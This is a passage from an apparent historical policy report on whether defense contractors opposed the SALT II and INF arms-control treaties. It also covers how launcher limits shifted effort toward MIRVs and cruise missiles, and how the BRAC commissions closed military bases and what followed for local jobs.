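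Of the explanations for the failure to ratify SALT II, industry opposition has the least evidence. Platt attributes the organized opposition to senators, retired officers and advocacy groups, and names no company. Kreps and colleagues observe that few interest groups lobby directly on arms control and that those that do tend to be ideological. Contractors could have blocked the treaty only if the American Security Council's campaign turned enough votes against it to matter and contractors' donations were essential to that campaign. The surviving accounts don't establish either condition.

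Although opponents kept SALT II from a vote, both countries largely observed its limits until 1986, when Reagan announced that the United States would no longer be bound by them. Thirty-three members of the Committee on the Present Danger, including Reagan, served in his first administration. The committee was disappointed that he kept to the treaty's limits, but those limits still allowed him to expand American forces considerably.

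## Procurement and stock-market records on the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty, which Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed on December 8, 1987, gave manufacturers more to object to than SALT II had. It required the United States to destroy two types of missile that had entered service only four years earlier and banned any ground-launched successor of similar range. Some Soviet officers and missile designers resisted the treaty, but there is little sign that the American manufacturers did.

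### Two missiles near the end of production

Martin Marietta built the Pershing II for the Army, and General Dynamics built the ground-launched cruise missile for the Air Force. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Euromissile Showdown* (2020), NATO decided in December 1979 to deploy 108 Pershing II launchers and 464 cruise missiles in Western Europe from 1983, unless negotiations with the Soviet Union succeeded first. In November 1981 Reagan offered to eliminate both weapons if the Soviets dismantled their SS-20s and two older types. Both companies therefore knew of the U.S. government's offer to eliminate their missiles two years before the first ones reached Europe.

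When the treaty was signed, the Army had deployed 108 Pershing IIs, but the Air Force only 256 cruise missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit*. Manufacturers had built more than were deployed. GAO's *INF Treaty* (1988), a report by Congress's auditors, listed 247 Pershing IIs and 442 cruise missiles for destruction, along with 178 older Pershing IAs. The total of 867 is slightly above the 846 missiles the United States eventually eliminated. General Dynamics had thus delivered nearly as many cruise missiles as NATO planned to deploy, though the Air Force might have ordered more as spares.

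GAO reported that the government spent $2.6 billion on the Pershing II program and $3.45 billion on the cruise missile through fiscal 1987. The Pentagon estimated that it would avoid spending another $459 million over the next two fiscal years, which is the best guide to what the manufacturers still had to lose. Their share was smaller, because that sum included soldiers' pay and operating costs. The Army estimated its savings on Pershing alone at $1,223 million, presumably over a longer period. Even if all of that money had been meant for Martin Marietta, it would have equaled only about a ninth of the company's $10.8 billion in undelivered orders at the end of 1987.

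Pershing's exact share of Martin Marietta's sales is unclear, but the program's cost allows a rough estimate. If the Army had spent the $2.6 billion evenly over the eight years from 1980 to 1987 and paid all of it to Martin Marietta, the company would have received $325 million a year, about 7 percent of its 1986 sales. The true share was probably higher in the busiest years of production, but some of the money must have gone to other firms and to the Army's own costs.

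### Share prices and executives' reactions

Aviation Week (1987) reported that the INF Treaty kept aerospace shares from matching a broad market rise the week Reagan and Gorbachev signed it, but defense stocks did not crash. Analysts still widely recommended Martin Marietta, citing its space programs and recent contracts.

A single week's prices are weak evidence because investors had expected the treaty and could have sold their shares earlier. They also had other reasons to be wary of defense companies, since the stock market had crashed in October and Aviation Week reported in November that military spending was heading for its third straight annual decrease.

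Two years later, investors reacted far more strongly to a planned budget cut. In November 1989 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney proposed cutting military spending by $180 billion over six years. The Los Angeles Times' *Dow Off 20.62 as Defense Issues Go Cold* reported that the next day Martin Marietta's shares fell 4½ points to 39½ and General Dynamics' fell 4⅞ to 44⅛. Each company lost about 10 percent of its value, while the Dow Jones average lost less than 1 percent. The budget cut threatened all of the companies' military products, whereas the treaty had banned one product from each.

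There is little record of what executives said about the treaty in 1987. On November 24, two weeks before the signing, Reagan visited Martin Marietta's operations near Denver, where the company's chairman, Tom Pownall, introduced him. According to the transcript at the Reagan Library (1987), Reagan told the employees that he hoped to sign a historic treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles, but did not mention that their company made one of them. He spent most of the speech praising their work on SDI and promised that "it will not be traded away." Although Pownall's introduction was not an endorsement of the treaty, campaigning publicly against it would have put him at odds with a president who had just promised to protect another program his company worked on.

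People connected with the Pershing later described the treaty as an achievement. *The Pershing Missile*, a corporate history by Martin Marietta's successor, Lockheed Martin, credits the missile with bringing the Soviets back to the negotiating table. A former director of the Pershing project, in an interview published by Orlando Memory, called the exchange of Pershing IIs for SS-20s "a big deal." These accounts flatter the company and do not show what its managers thought when they were about to lose the work.

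Martin Marietta and General Dynamics had ways to object to the treaty, including through their trade group. The *AIA 1987 Annual Report* lists executives of both companies on the executive committee of the Aerospace Industries Association.

### Why the manufacturers had little reason to fight

Because production was well advanced, the treaty cost the companies less than a ban in 1981 would have. But Kurth's follow-on imperative predicts that a company at the end of a production run will want a successor weapon, and the treaty ruled one out. Nearly finished production can therefore explain why the companies did not fight for their remaining orders better than it can explain why they accepted the loss of the market.

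Their other contracts are a better explanation. Reagan Library's *11/24/1987 Denver*, the White House briefing file for Reagan's visit, includes a company profile that shows how little Martin Marietta depended on Pershing. The company had more than 68,000 employees. It was the assembly contractor for the MX and for a new single-warhead ICBM, and the Air Force had raised its order for Titan IV space rockets from ten to 23. It also had several SDI contracts. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported in January that Martin Marietta had record sales of $5.165 billion and a record backlog of orders.

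The INF Treaty banned General Dynamics' ground-launched cruise missile, which the Air Force had adapted from the Navy's Tomahawk, but it did not restrict cruise missiles launched from ships, submarines or aircraft. The treaty also affected only a small part of the nuclear weapons business. The Christian Science Monitor's *Milestone treaty just a start, leaders say* put the banned missiles at about 3 percent of the superpowers' arsenals.

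A company's other contracts do not necessarily help the people who made the banned product. Martin Marietta built the Pershing II near Orlando, Florida, but much of its work on ICBMs and rockets was in Colorado. In August 1988 it announced $122 million in Army orders for Copperhead antitank projectiles from Orlando, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Martin Marietta Gets 2 Army Weapons Contracts*. The orders extended existing production into 1990, so they were probably not compensation for losing the Pershing.

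Reagan's support for the treaty gave contractors an extra reason for caution, since he was also the main sponsor of SDI. But his support cannot fully explain their caution, because they had also avoided an open fight over SALT II under Carter, whom conservatives distrusted.

The number of jobs at stake is harder to judge. GAO's *INF Treaty* (1989) counted the positions the Pentagon had authorized for the two missiles in June 1988, when the treaty took effect.

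| Missile | Military posts | Civilian posts | Planned by the end of fiscal 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-launched cruise missile | 8,585 | 1,099 | None |
| Pershing | 6,974 | 43 | 885 |

About 93 percent of the 16,701 posts GAO counted were military. The Pentagon planned to remove people through reassignment, retirement or separation, and soldiers who moved to another unit kept their jobs. The missiles' operating bases were in Europe, so few American towns lost a large employer when the bases closed. The GAO figures explain why the treaty caused little trouble over bases. But they cover only the Pentagon's own personnel, so they don't show how many factory workers lost their jobs.

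Reports about defense jobs that December concerned the federal budget. Ten days after the signing, the Los Angeles Times' *Possible Budget Cuts Peril Defense Jobs in Orange County* described a proposal to give NASA's space station $425 million of the $767 million the agency had requested. McDonnell Douglas had planned to hire at least 1,000 people for the project, and its spokesman said the company was "disappointed." Contractors were evidently willing to complain publicly, if mildly, about some government decisions. The much larger job losses of the 1990s also resulted from budget cuts.

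The evidence is weaker that the government won the industry's consent by promising to modernize other weapons. Defense analysts told Aviation Week that the treaty would shift the arms race toward advanced nonnuclear weapons, so manufacturers could reasonably expect new business. But NATO's leaders avoided discussing modernization at their summit in March 1988, according to Aviation Week (1988). Three months after the signing, the allies had not yet confirmed any firm promise of new missiles that contractors may have received for accepting the treaty.

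One program benefited from the treaty even though it lost many of its targets. The Army was developing interceptors to protect NATO bases from Soviet missiles, including two types that the treaty would abolish. Shortly before the signing, the Los Angeles Times' *‘Insurance’ Despite Arms Pact* reported that program officials were looking for new reasons to continue and that Congress had added $75 million. An aide to Senator Pete Wilson called the interceptors an "ace in the hole" against Soviet cheating. By some estimates, full production could have cost $11 billion. In this account, Army officers, senators and the Israeli government promoted the program, and the manufacturers stood to gain without having to ask for anything.

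### The claim that boycotts brought about the treaty

The disarmament campaigner Timmon Wallis, in *How Boycott and Divestment Campaigns Helped Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, argues that industry helped bring about the treaty. By his account, the mass protests of the early 1980s did not change American policy, and the movement had faded by Reagan's second term. Activists then turned to the companies, calling for boycotts of General Electric's light bulbs, Morton Thiokol's table salt and AT&T's telephone service. Some cities passed binding laws against investing in nuclear weapons companies or giving them contracts. Wallis believes that the companies asked the Reagan administration for relief, and that Reagan gave up the cruise missile to calm the movement and protect the rest of his weapons programs.

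Some companies disliked the attention. AT&T's chairman insisted that his company played "but a small part" in the nuclear industry, which fits Nixon's suspicion in 1970 that Bell Laboratories wanted to leave missile defense because of bad publicity. Ford sued a California county over its divestment policy, but not until March 1988, after Reagan had signed the treaty. It dropped the suit after a public hearing brought out its Pentagon contracts. Morton Thiokol said after a year that the boycott had not affected its business.

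Wallis concedes that there is "no direct evidence" of the effect of divestment on the nuclear industry. He cites no letter or meeting in which a company asked Reagan for an arms agreement. None of the boycotted companies he names was the prime contractor for either missile. Those contractors, Martin Marietta and General Dynamics, sold little that a household could boycott. About 500 people, half the number expected, demonstrated near the Pershing plant in October 1983, according to Southern Changes' *Demonstrating at Weapon World* (1983).

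Reagan had also proposed eliminating the missiles in 1981, years before the boycotts that Wallis describes. The Soviet answer had changed by 1987. Wallis acknowledges that Gorbachev made far larger concessions than his predecessors, agreeing to destroy about twice as many missiles as the United States, but argues that these concessions do not fully explain the treaty. The concessions do explain its timing better than the boycotts do.

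Wallis is more persuasive when he argues that the industry could easily spare the cruise missile, but he overstates the point when he writes that the manufacturers had built all the missiles and sent them to Europe. According to the treaty's count, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Some Could Become Museum Pieces*, 260 of the 689 newer missiles were in storage.

### Who opposed ratification

The most prominent opponents of the treaty were conservative politicians. Three Republican presidential candidates, Jack Kemp, Pete du Pont and Pat Robertson, campaigned against it. Kemp (1987), in *INF Arms Control*, warned that removing the missiles would endanger NATO. Time's *An Offer They Can Refuse* reported that 63 percent of Republicans liked the treaty, about the same share as of all adults. It attributed the candidates' opposition to their having little chance of the nomination without the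 support of the most committed conservatives.

Other critics objected on military grounds to the treaty's ban on conventional as well as nuclear ground-launched cruise missiles. An article in the Los Angeles Times, *Cruise Missile Ban Skews Ground Forces’ Balance*, argued that NATO needed the conventional missiles because a defender must spread out its forces and be able to strike quickly wherever an attacker concentrates. This argument would have suited General Dynamics, which might have sold the Air Force a conventional version, but the company does not appear to have made it publicly.

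The Senate approved the treaty 93 to 5 in May 1988. Republicans Jesse Helms, Gordon Humphrey, Steve Symms and Malcolm Wallop and Democrat Ernest Hollings voted against it. Wallop had attended Reagan's speech at Martin Marietta six months earlier. He had long advocated missile defense and deeply distrusted arms agreements with the Soviet Union, so his vote can be explained without Martin Marietta's Pershing contract.

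### Missile contracts after the 2018 announcement

On October 20, 2018, President Trump announced the United States would leave the INF Treaty. ICAN and PAX, two groups that campaign against nuclear weapons, counted the missile contracts the government awarded over the next three months. Shephard Media's *Missile contracts surge as US exits arms treaty* reports their results.

| Company | New contracts | Value |
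|---|---|---|
| Raytheon | 44 | $537 million |
| Lockheed Martin | 36 | $268 million |
| Boeing | 4 | $245 million |
| All six companies counted | not given | more than $1.1 billion |

These figures include no comparison with earlier periods, so they do not show that the withdrawal caused a surge. Raytheon's contracts averaged about $12 million, which looks more like routine business than the start of major new programs. Large weapons contracts also take a long time to arrange, so the government had probably planned many of these before Trump's announcement. The report acknowledged uncertainty about whether all the contracts were for new nuclear weapons, and it counted missiles of any range, including types the treaty had never banned.

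ICAN's director, Beatrice Fihn, called on Congress to investigate lobbying by the three companies, but she offered no evidence that any of them had asked for the withdrawal. The US government had other reasons to leave. The Obama administration had accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014, and Russia put the disputed missile into service in 2017. *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021) adds that the United States and Russia both felt the treaty limited their response to Chinese and North Korean missiles.

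Manufacturers gained a stake in the end of the INF Treaty before the United States withdrew, as they had with the ABM Treaty. In 2017 Congress began funding nonnuclear ground-launched missiles to counter Russia's missile. The United States formally withdrew on August 2, 2019. Later that month it tested a ground-launched cruise missile, a modified Tomahawk like those it had destroyed under the treaty.

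## Weapons-program histories: how limits on some arms shifted effort to MIRVs and cruise missiles

The INF Treaty ended General Dynamics' ground-launched cruise missile, but the company kept building the Tomahawk for ships and submarines. This is a case of displacement, in which money and effort move from a weapon or activity that is limited to one that is not. Displacement gives a manufacturer less reason to fight a limit, and it reduces what the limit achieves. The main Cold War examples are MIRVs and cruise missiles, which both became important while the superpowers were limiting missile launchers. Histories of the two programs help show whether the limits caused the shift.

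### Counting launchers, adding warheads

Negotiators have to limit something each side can count from a distance. The Interim Agreement of 1972, the half of SALT I that covered offensive weapons, counted silos and submarine launch tubes. Satellite photographs could show these but not how many warheads a missile carried. The American military also wanted a simple count, and Admiral Moorer's *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1971) recommended limiting each side's total number of missiles.

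Once a treaty fixes the number of launchers, a government that wants more firepower can pay for more warheads per missile, better accuracy, or weapons the treaty does not cover. AI developers under a cap on training compute might similarly put more effort into whatever the cap left out. Defense contractors keep their work because the new equipment goes into the old silos. Boeing could still assemble Minuteman missiles and General Electric could still make their reentry vehicles, although the Air Force was adding no launchers.

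The Air Force converted 550 of its 1,000 Minuteman missiles to the Minuteman III, which carried three warheads instead of one. The other 450 missiles still had one warhead each, so the force grew from 1,000 warheads to 2,100, the figure given in the *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972). The number of launchers stayed at 1,000.

Extra warheads also make it easier to destroy an enemy missile in its silo. Leitenberg's *The Origin of MIRV* cites a calculation for a 50-kiloton warhead that typically lands within an eighth of a mile of its target. One such warhead has about a 62 percent chance of destroying a moderately hardened silo. Three have about a 95 percent chance if they fail independently, because the chance that all three fail is 0.38 × 0.38 × 0.38, or about 5 percent.

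The table shows how warhead numbers grew. The 1972 figures come from a letter that Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, sent to Ronald Reagan that June, as reported in Kieninger's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (2016). The 1980 totals are the Pentagon's, and the last row is General Edward Rowny's recollection in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny*.

| Count | United States | Soviet Union |
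|---|---|---|
| Missile warheads, June 1972 | 5,900 | 3,700 |
| All long-range warheads and bombs, January 1980 | 9,200 | 6,000 |
| ICBM warheads only, around 1980 | 2,000 | 6,000 |

The first two rows are not strictly comparable, because the 1980 totals include bomber weapons. Rowny's Soviet figure is probably too high for 1980, since it equals the Pentagon's count of all Soviet long-range weapons. But the Soviets took a large lead in ICBM warheads. They began deploying MIRVs on ICBMs about four years after the Americans, but their missiles were bigger. The SS-18 could carry eight to ten warheads, while a Minuteman III carried three.

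The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had warned of this in 1969, when it predicted Soviet missiles with up to eight warheads each by 1978. Its director, Gerard Smith, said that leaving some weapons unlimited would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels."

### The programs tied to SALT I

Military support for SALT I depended partly on new weapons. *SALT Ends in Success*, a chapter of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's official history, records that in February 1971 the chiefs agreed to keep supporting the American negotiating proposal as long as approved programs were not slowed or cut. In July they warned that an interim agreement lasting more than two years would harm current and future programs, but the one Nixon signed ran for five years.

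The Nixon administration went ahead with the Trident submarine missile, the B-1 bomber, and studies for what became the MX. According to Cameron's *What History Can Teach* (2020), it did so partly to win over conservatives and the Defense Department. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird insisted that American promises to allies would not be credible without such improvements. Within a month of the signing, he also recommended faster work on Trident and a new submarine-launched cruise missile (Huisken, *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control*, 1980).

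These programs served as side payments, but the administration did not invent most of them for that purpose. Leitenberg dates the approval of the program that became Trident to September 1971, eight months before the signing of SALT I. He traces the dispute over the B-1 to the B-70, a Kennedy-era bomber. SALT I probably made it easier for supporters of both weapons to get money. Only the cruise missile proposal came after the agreement, so it is the best candidate for a weapon that arms control helped create.

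### From bargaining chip to weapon

Ballistic missiles had replaced long-range cruise missiles in the late 1950s, but in 1971 and 1972 American weapon designers concluded that they could build a much better cruise missile. The submarine version was about 20 feet long, fit in a torpedo tube, and looked about as large as a seagull on radar. It could fly below 200 feet, and its computer corrected its course by comparing the height of the ground with stored maps. Designers expected it to land within 100 to 300 feet of its target, and in tests it flew more than 2,000 miles.

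Huisken found that neither Laird nor John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, had a convincing military reason for the cruise missile in 1972. Laird wanted to show the Soviets that the United States would match their buildup. Foster worried that advanced air defenses might stop ballistic warheads. American officials also wanted the missile for bargaining. The Soviets had cruise missiles on ships and submarines and had apparently refused to include them in SALT I. The officials thought the Soviets would have little reason to negotiate until the United States had a similar weapon to trade.

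The United States had a chance to trade away the cruise missile in November 1974, when President Ford and Brezhnev met at Vladivostok and outlined SALT II. Each side could have up to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, including up to 1,320 launchers for missiles with MIRVs. Missiles on bombers would count toward the total if their range exceeded 600 kilometers. The Soviets understood this to include cruise missiles, while the Americans said it covered only ballistic ones. Huisken sides with the Soviets, because the United States was developing long-range cruise missiles for its bombers but no ballistic ones. A month later, the Pentagon decided to keep two cruise missile programs, partly because this would help in the negotiations.

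By 1975, military officials had found uses for the cruise missile and no longer wanted to trade it away. James Schlesinger, then defense secretary, resisted limits because he expected cruise missiles to be valuable with nonnuclear warheads. Several European allies wanted a ground-launched version. In January 1976, Kissinger returned from Moscow with a tentative deal that would have banned sea-launched cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometers and limited those on bombers to 2,500 kilometers. The Defense Department was among the deal's strongest critics. In February, the administration proposed leaving cruise missiles to a later treaty.

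In January 1977, a Pentagon review approved further development of every version of the cruise missile, along with the new ground-launched missile that the INF Treaty would later ban. After Carter canceled the B-1 that year, his administration presented a large force of air-launched cruise missiles as an answer to the growing Soviet ICBM force. The cruise missile's history shows the risk of developing a weapon as a bargaining chip, because a government has to develop it far enough to worry its opponent, and by then its own military may want to keep it.

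### Did the treaties cause the shift?

SALT I cannot explain the origin of MIRVs, because the main decisions came before the talks began in 1969. Ted Greenwood's *Making the MIRV* (1975), one of the most detailed histories, traces the weapon to several groups that wanted it for different reasons. Leitenberg, who draws on Greenwood, dates the key decisions to 1964. The first flight test took place in August 1968.

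In 1961 and 1962, Pentagon planners found that they had more targets than Minuteman missiles. The Joint Chiefs at first preferred one large warhead per missile, but civilian officials persuaded them that several would be better. McNamara wanted to show that missile defense was futile and to refuse the chiefs' requests for many more ICBMs. MIRVs let him cover more targets with the same number of launchers. In this respect, a limit on launchers shifted effort to MIRVs, but it was a limit McNamara was trying to impose on US forces years before any treaty.

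The National Academies give more weight to Soviet defenses, describing the MIRV decision as largely a response to the missile-defense system around Moscow. Laird denied this in March 1969, telling senators that MIRV funding had begun before the United States discovered the system. He had a motive to deny it, because if MIRVs were a response to Soviet defenses, a ban on missile defenses would have removed a main justification for them. But his denial fits the American response to the ABM Treaty. The treaty left the Soviets with very few interceptors for MIRVs to overwhelm, yet the physicist Richard Garwin recalled of MIRVs that "we did not really consider giving them up."

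The *Special SALT BriefNotes* state that the United States had no plans for more land-based launchers, so the Interim Agreement's ceiling on them shifted little American effort from new silos to new warheads. The ceiling could have had more effect on the Soviets, who had been adding launchers quickly. But design work on two of their MIRVed missiles, the SS-17 and SS-19, began in 1965 and 1966, according to a table that Leitenberg reproduces. The freeze therefore did not start those missile programs, though it may have encouraged the Soviets to put more warheads on each missile.

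The weapons that the negotiations failed to stop mattered more than the ones they limited. In 1969 the arms control agency proposed that both sides suspend MIRV tests if the Soviets started no new missiles, according to General Wheeler's *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1969). Smith also wanted to offer a freeze banning both MIRVs and missile defenses, but Nixon forbade him to present it.

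Under pressure from Congress, the administration proposed a MIRV ban in April 1970. Kieninger argues that Kissinger designed it to fail. The proposal required inspections inside the Soviet Union, which the Soviets were sure to refuse, and banned testing and deployment but not production. The Soviets proposed to ban production and deployment but not testing, which would have let them catch up with the Americans. An advisory committee under John McCloy told Nixon that the United States could verify a ban without inspectors. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2016) also judges concerns about verification "hardly decisive". It remains unknown whether the Soviets would have accepted a serious offer.

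The physicist Herbert York thought no administrative decision could have stopped MIRVs. Several independent projects were producing the technology, including a rocket stage that could release satellites one after another. Leitenberg replies that the Soviets had comparable technology for their Venus probes in the early 1960s but did not turn it into MIRVs at the time. He is right that someone in government had to want the weapon. York may still be right that canceling a single project would not have stopped MIRVs, because another could have supplied the technology.

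### Limits meant to steer the competition

Some American officials wanted limits because they expected the resulting shift in effort to favor the United States. Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that governments often use arms control to gain an advantage over a rival, for example by shifting competition from the number of weapons to their quality. Smith noted in March 1971 that the Soviets had chosen to build more missiles and the Americans more warheads, so a limit on missiles alone suited the United States. Laird called the American lead in warheads "the last frontier of US advantage." In June 1972 Kissinger told senators that the Interim Agreement had confined the competition to technology, where he thought the United States was well ahead.

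Maurer's most detailed evidence concerns missile defense. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American computers and electronics would eventually produce a much better system than the Soviets could build. When they saw that Congress would not pay for 12 sites, they supported strict limits to hold the Soviets back in the meantime. They also wanted to keep the right to test new equipment, even though a total ban would have been easier to verify. Defense Department and White House officials insisted on a withdrawal clause, which President George W. Bush used three decades later.

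Cameron adds that presidents needed new technology to reassure allies, who doubted that the United States would risk its own cities to defend them. McNamara had made a similar argument for the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. He told the Senate that the treaty could increase the American lead because it still allowed underground testing, which the United States was better at.

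On this evidence, arms control channeled the competition toward weapons that American officials already wanted, but they misjudged how long their advantage would last. The OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, describes how new Soviet missiles that complied with SALT I came to threaten Minuteman. By April 1973 Kissinger was warning Nixon that unlimited MIRVs could eventually put the United States at a disadvantage. In May, with American MIRVs already deployed, he asked Brezhnev to forgo MIRV tests on land-based missiles, which the Soviets had not yet begun. Brezhnev refused. Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward."

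### What contractors contributed

The best evidence that a contractor influenced MIRVs comes from Harvey Sapolsky, a historian of the Navy's missile program, whom Leitenberg quotes. Sapolsky wrote that an Air Force contractor proposed independently aimed warheads in the summer of 1964, just as the Navy was beginning to design its next missile. In November, defense officials ordered the Navy to include them. The contractor may have influenced the timing or the design, but Pentagon planners had been considering the idea for at least two years. Lockheed claimed in a history of its submarine missiles that the concept had "changed the course of national policy," which Leitenberg calls somewhat grandiose.

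The cruise missile divided defense contractors. Garwin, who had promoted an air-launched version since the mid-1960s, recalled that the Air Force kept canceling it because it threatened the B-1 bomber. Rockwell, which built the B-1, had the same reason to oppose the missile, while Boeing and General Dynamics competed for the contract to build it. President Carter had to choose between a new bomber and a new missile.

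Program histories reliably establish the order of events, which can be enough to refute a claim about cause. Memos and minutes can show what officials hoped to gain. But neither the dates nor the documents can show which weapons the two countries would have built without a treaty. Like the studies of Safeguard, the histories also rely mainly on government records. York noted that ideas and people moved among the projects that led to MIRVs, so a company's engineer could have shaped a military requirement before any official wrote it down.

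### Counting warheads and banning whole classes

Later negotiators closed some of the gaps in SALT I. Under the Vladivostok outline, any missile of a type tested with MIRVs counted as having them, whatever it carried. SALT II kept the ceiling of 1,320 but allowed only 1,200 ballistic missiles within it, leaving 120 places for bombers with long-range cruise missiles. Huisken thought this virtually guaranteed that the Soviets would modernize their bombers and eventually equip them with such missiles.

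START I limited warheads as well as launchers, so tripling the warheads on a missile now used up more of a country's allowance. The count was still incomplete under New START, which counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. None of these treaties limited accuracy. Cameron recounts that the strategist Thomas Schelling complained in 1985 that negotiators were arguing over numbers while neglecting qualities, such as accuracy and speed, that could make a first strike more tempting.

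A ban on a whole class of weapons leaves fewer gaps within that class. The SALT agreements did not cover the Soviet SS-20, a shortened version of an ICBM with three warheads and a range of more than 3,000 miles. The INF Treaty abolished it and every other ground-launched missile in its range. But, as Maurer notes, the treaty covered only land-based missiles and bound only two countries, so China could build as many of the banned types as it wanted.

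## Commission records and employment studies on closing military bases

Closing bases in the United States was politically harder than emptying the INF missile bases in Europe, because each American base had a representative and two senators to defend it. Congress eventually got around its members' resistance through Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC), in which an independent commission settles a list of bases that Congress can reject only as a whole. Five BRAC rounds between 1988 and 2005 closed about 120 major bases. BRAC is the clearest case of the US government imposing heavy losses on particular places after the Cold War and then helping them recover.

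### How a 1977 law stopped closures

For most of American history, presidents opened and closed bases largely as they saw fit. After the Pentagon shut many World War II bases in the 1960s and 1970s, Congress passed a law in 1977 to slow closures. The Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)* explains that the law applies to any base above a threshold, currently 300 civilian posts. Before closing one, the Pentagon had to notify Congress, study the effects on the local economy, the environment and military strategy, and then wait. Opponents could challenge the studies in court.

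The law gave local members of Congress warning of closures and time to organize against them, though it did not forbid closures. Congress also controls the money for military construction, and members had good reason to protect a colleague's base if they might need the same favor later. According to GAO, the law's requirements effectively prevented closures between 1977 and 1988.

In October 1988 Congress let a commission choose which bases to close and exempted its choices from some older requirements. The defense secretary appointed the members, and the Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures* reports complaints that the selection was partisan. A second law, in November 1990, created new commissions for 1991, 1993 and 1995. The president nominated their members and the Senate confirmed them.

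### From the Pentagon's list to a closed base

A round of base closures begins with a plan for the forces the country will need and an inventory of its bases. The Pentagon publishes the criteria it will use to compare the bases. In 2005, the last round, four of the eight criteria concerned military value and took priority. The others covered costs and savings, the economic effect on nearby communities, the capacity of the places that would receive the units, and the environment. Officials had to certify their data, and GAO reviewed the process.

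The defense secretary then sends a list to the commission, which holds public hearings, visits bases and may change the list. Congressional Research Service (2005) notes that seven of the nine commissioners had to agree to add a base that the secretary had left off. GAO's *Military Bases* (2013) reports that the 2005 commission approved 119 of the Pentagon's recommendations unchanged, altered 58, rejected 13 and added five of its own. The commission saved the Portsmouth naval shipyard in Maine, for example. Communities therefore had a real chance to argue their case, but to commissioners who did not depend on their votes.

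The president then either approves the whole list or returns it to the commission for revision. The round ends if he never approves a list. Once he approves one, Congress has 45 days to pass a joint resolution rejecting all of it. Otherwise the list becomes binding, and the Pentagon must begin the closures within two years and finish within six.

### Why local opposition lost its force

Because Congress votes on the whole list, members cannot trade votes to rescue one base at a time. The 1991 list closed 26 major bases and realigned 17, which stayed open but lost some of their work. Even if each of the 43 had been in a different House district, about nine tenths of House members would have had no major base on the list. Those members had little reason to reject the list and risk their own bases in the next attempt. Some of their districts also gained units from the bases that closed.

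The default in favor of closure matters as much. Before 1988, bases stayed open if Congress did nothing, but under BRAC the bases on an approved list close unless Congress rejects it. A president who has just approved a list can be expected to veto a resolution against it, so in practice opponents need two thirds of both houses. Opponents of a treaty need only 34 senators to block it. In 2005 the House voted down a resolution to reject the list.

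BRAC also gives members of Congress political cover, because they can denounce a base closure in their own state or district, and even vote against the list, without stopping the other closures.

### Results by round

The figures for the first four rounds come from the Department of Defense's *Comparing BRAC Rounds* (2005), and those for the 2005 round come from GAO's 2013 report.

| Round | Major bases closed | Major bases realigned | Cost (billions) | Yearly savings afterward (billions) |
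|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 16 | 4 | $2.7 | $0.9 |
| 1991 | 26 | 17 | $5.2 | $2.0 |
| 1993 | 28 | 12 | $7.6 | $2.6 |
| 1995 | 27 | 22 | $6.5 | $1.7 |
| 2005 | 24 | 24 | $35.1 | $3.8 |

Closing bases saves money slowly because the Pentagon must first move units and build new space for them. After six years, the 1991 round had saved $1.9 billion more than it cost and the 1993 round $0.2 billion more, according to Pentagon data charted by Wilcox and Stublen (2017). The 1988 and 1995 rounds had not quite broken even.

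GAO's *Military Base Closures* (2005) estimated the net savings from the first four rounds of closures at $28.9 billion through fiscal 2003 and about $7 billion a year after that. GAO called the savings substantial but the figures imprecise. They are estimates of what the Pentagon would have spent on bases that no longer exist, and the military services rarely updated them.

The Pentagon's cost figures have errors in both directions. They left out $1.9 billion in federal aid to communities, which would reduce the net savings by about 7 percent. But they included $8.3 billion for environmental cleanup, much of which the Pentagon would have owed even if the bases had stayed open. Leaving out all the cleanup would raise the net savings by 29 percent. These corrections suggest that the first four rounds did save money, unless the services' estimates of avoided spending were badly inflated. *Base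 Instincts* (2025), by the advocacy group Taxpayers for Common Sense, estimates that all five rounds together save $13.8 billion a year.

### What happened to jobs and incomes

By October 2003, new employers on the closed or realigned bases had created 92,921 jobs, equal to 72 percent of the 129,649 civilian jobs lost there. According to GAO's figures for individual bases, 25 of the 73 bases had at least as many new jobs as they had lost, while 28 had replaced less than half.

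| Base | Civilian jobs lost | Jobs created by October 2003 | Share replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pease Air Force Base, New Hampshire | 400 | 5,124 | 1,281% |
| Mather Air Force Base, California | 1,012 | 4,498 | 444% |
| Charleston Naval Complex, South Carolina | 6,272 | 3,339 | 53% |
| Kelly Air Force Base, Texas | 10,912 | 5,108 | 47% |
| McClellan Air Force Base, California | 8,828 | 3,823 | 43% |
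| Philadelphia Naval Complex, Pennsylvania | 8,119 | 2,732 | 34% |
| Mare Island Naval Shipyard, California | 7,567 | 1,363 | 18% |
| Fort Sheridan, Illinois | 1,681 | 0 | 0% |

The four bases that lost the most civilian jobs, Kelly, McClellan, Philadelphia and Mare Island, all did large-scale repair or shipyard work. Together they had replaced only 37 percent of those jobs, while the other 69 bases had replaced 85 percent of theirs. A runway is easy to reuse as a civilian airport, but few private employers need thousands of workers to overhaul warships or military aircraft. These industrial bases most resemble a contractor's plant, so their record is more relevant to weapons manufacturers. Some of the gap may reflect timing, since Kelly and McClellan were in the 1995 round and had less time to recover.

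These counts don't show who got the new jobs or what the jobs paid. They also leave out jobs gained or lost elsewhere in the area, so they can be misleading. For example, Castle Air Force Base in Merced County, California, had replaced 190 percent of its lost civilian jobs, but the county's unemployment rate in 2004 was 15.8 percent, the highest of the 62 communities GAO studied.

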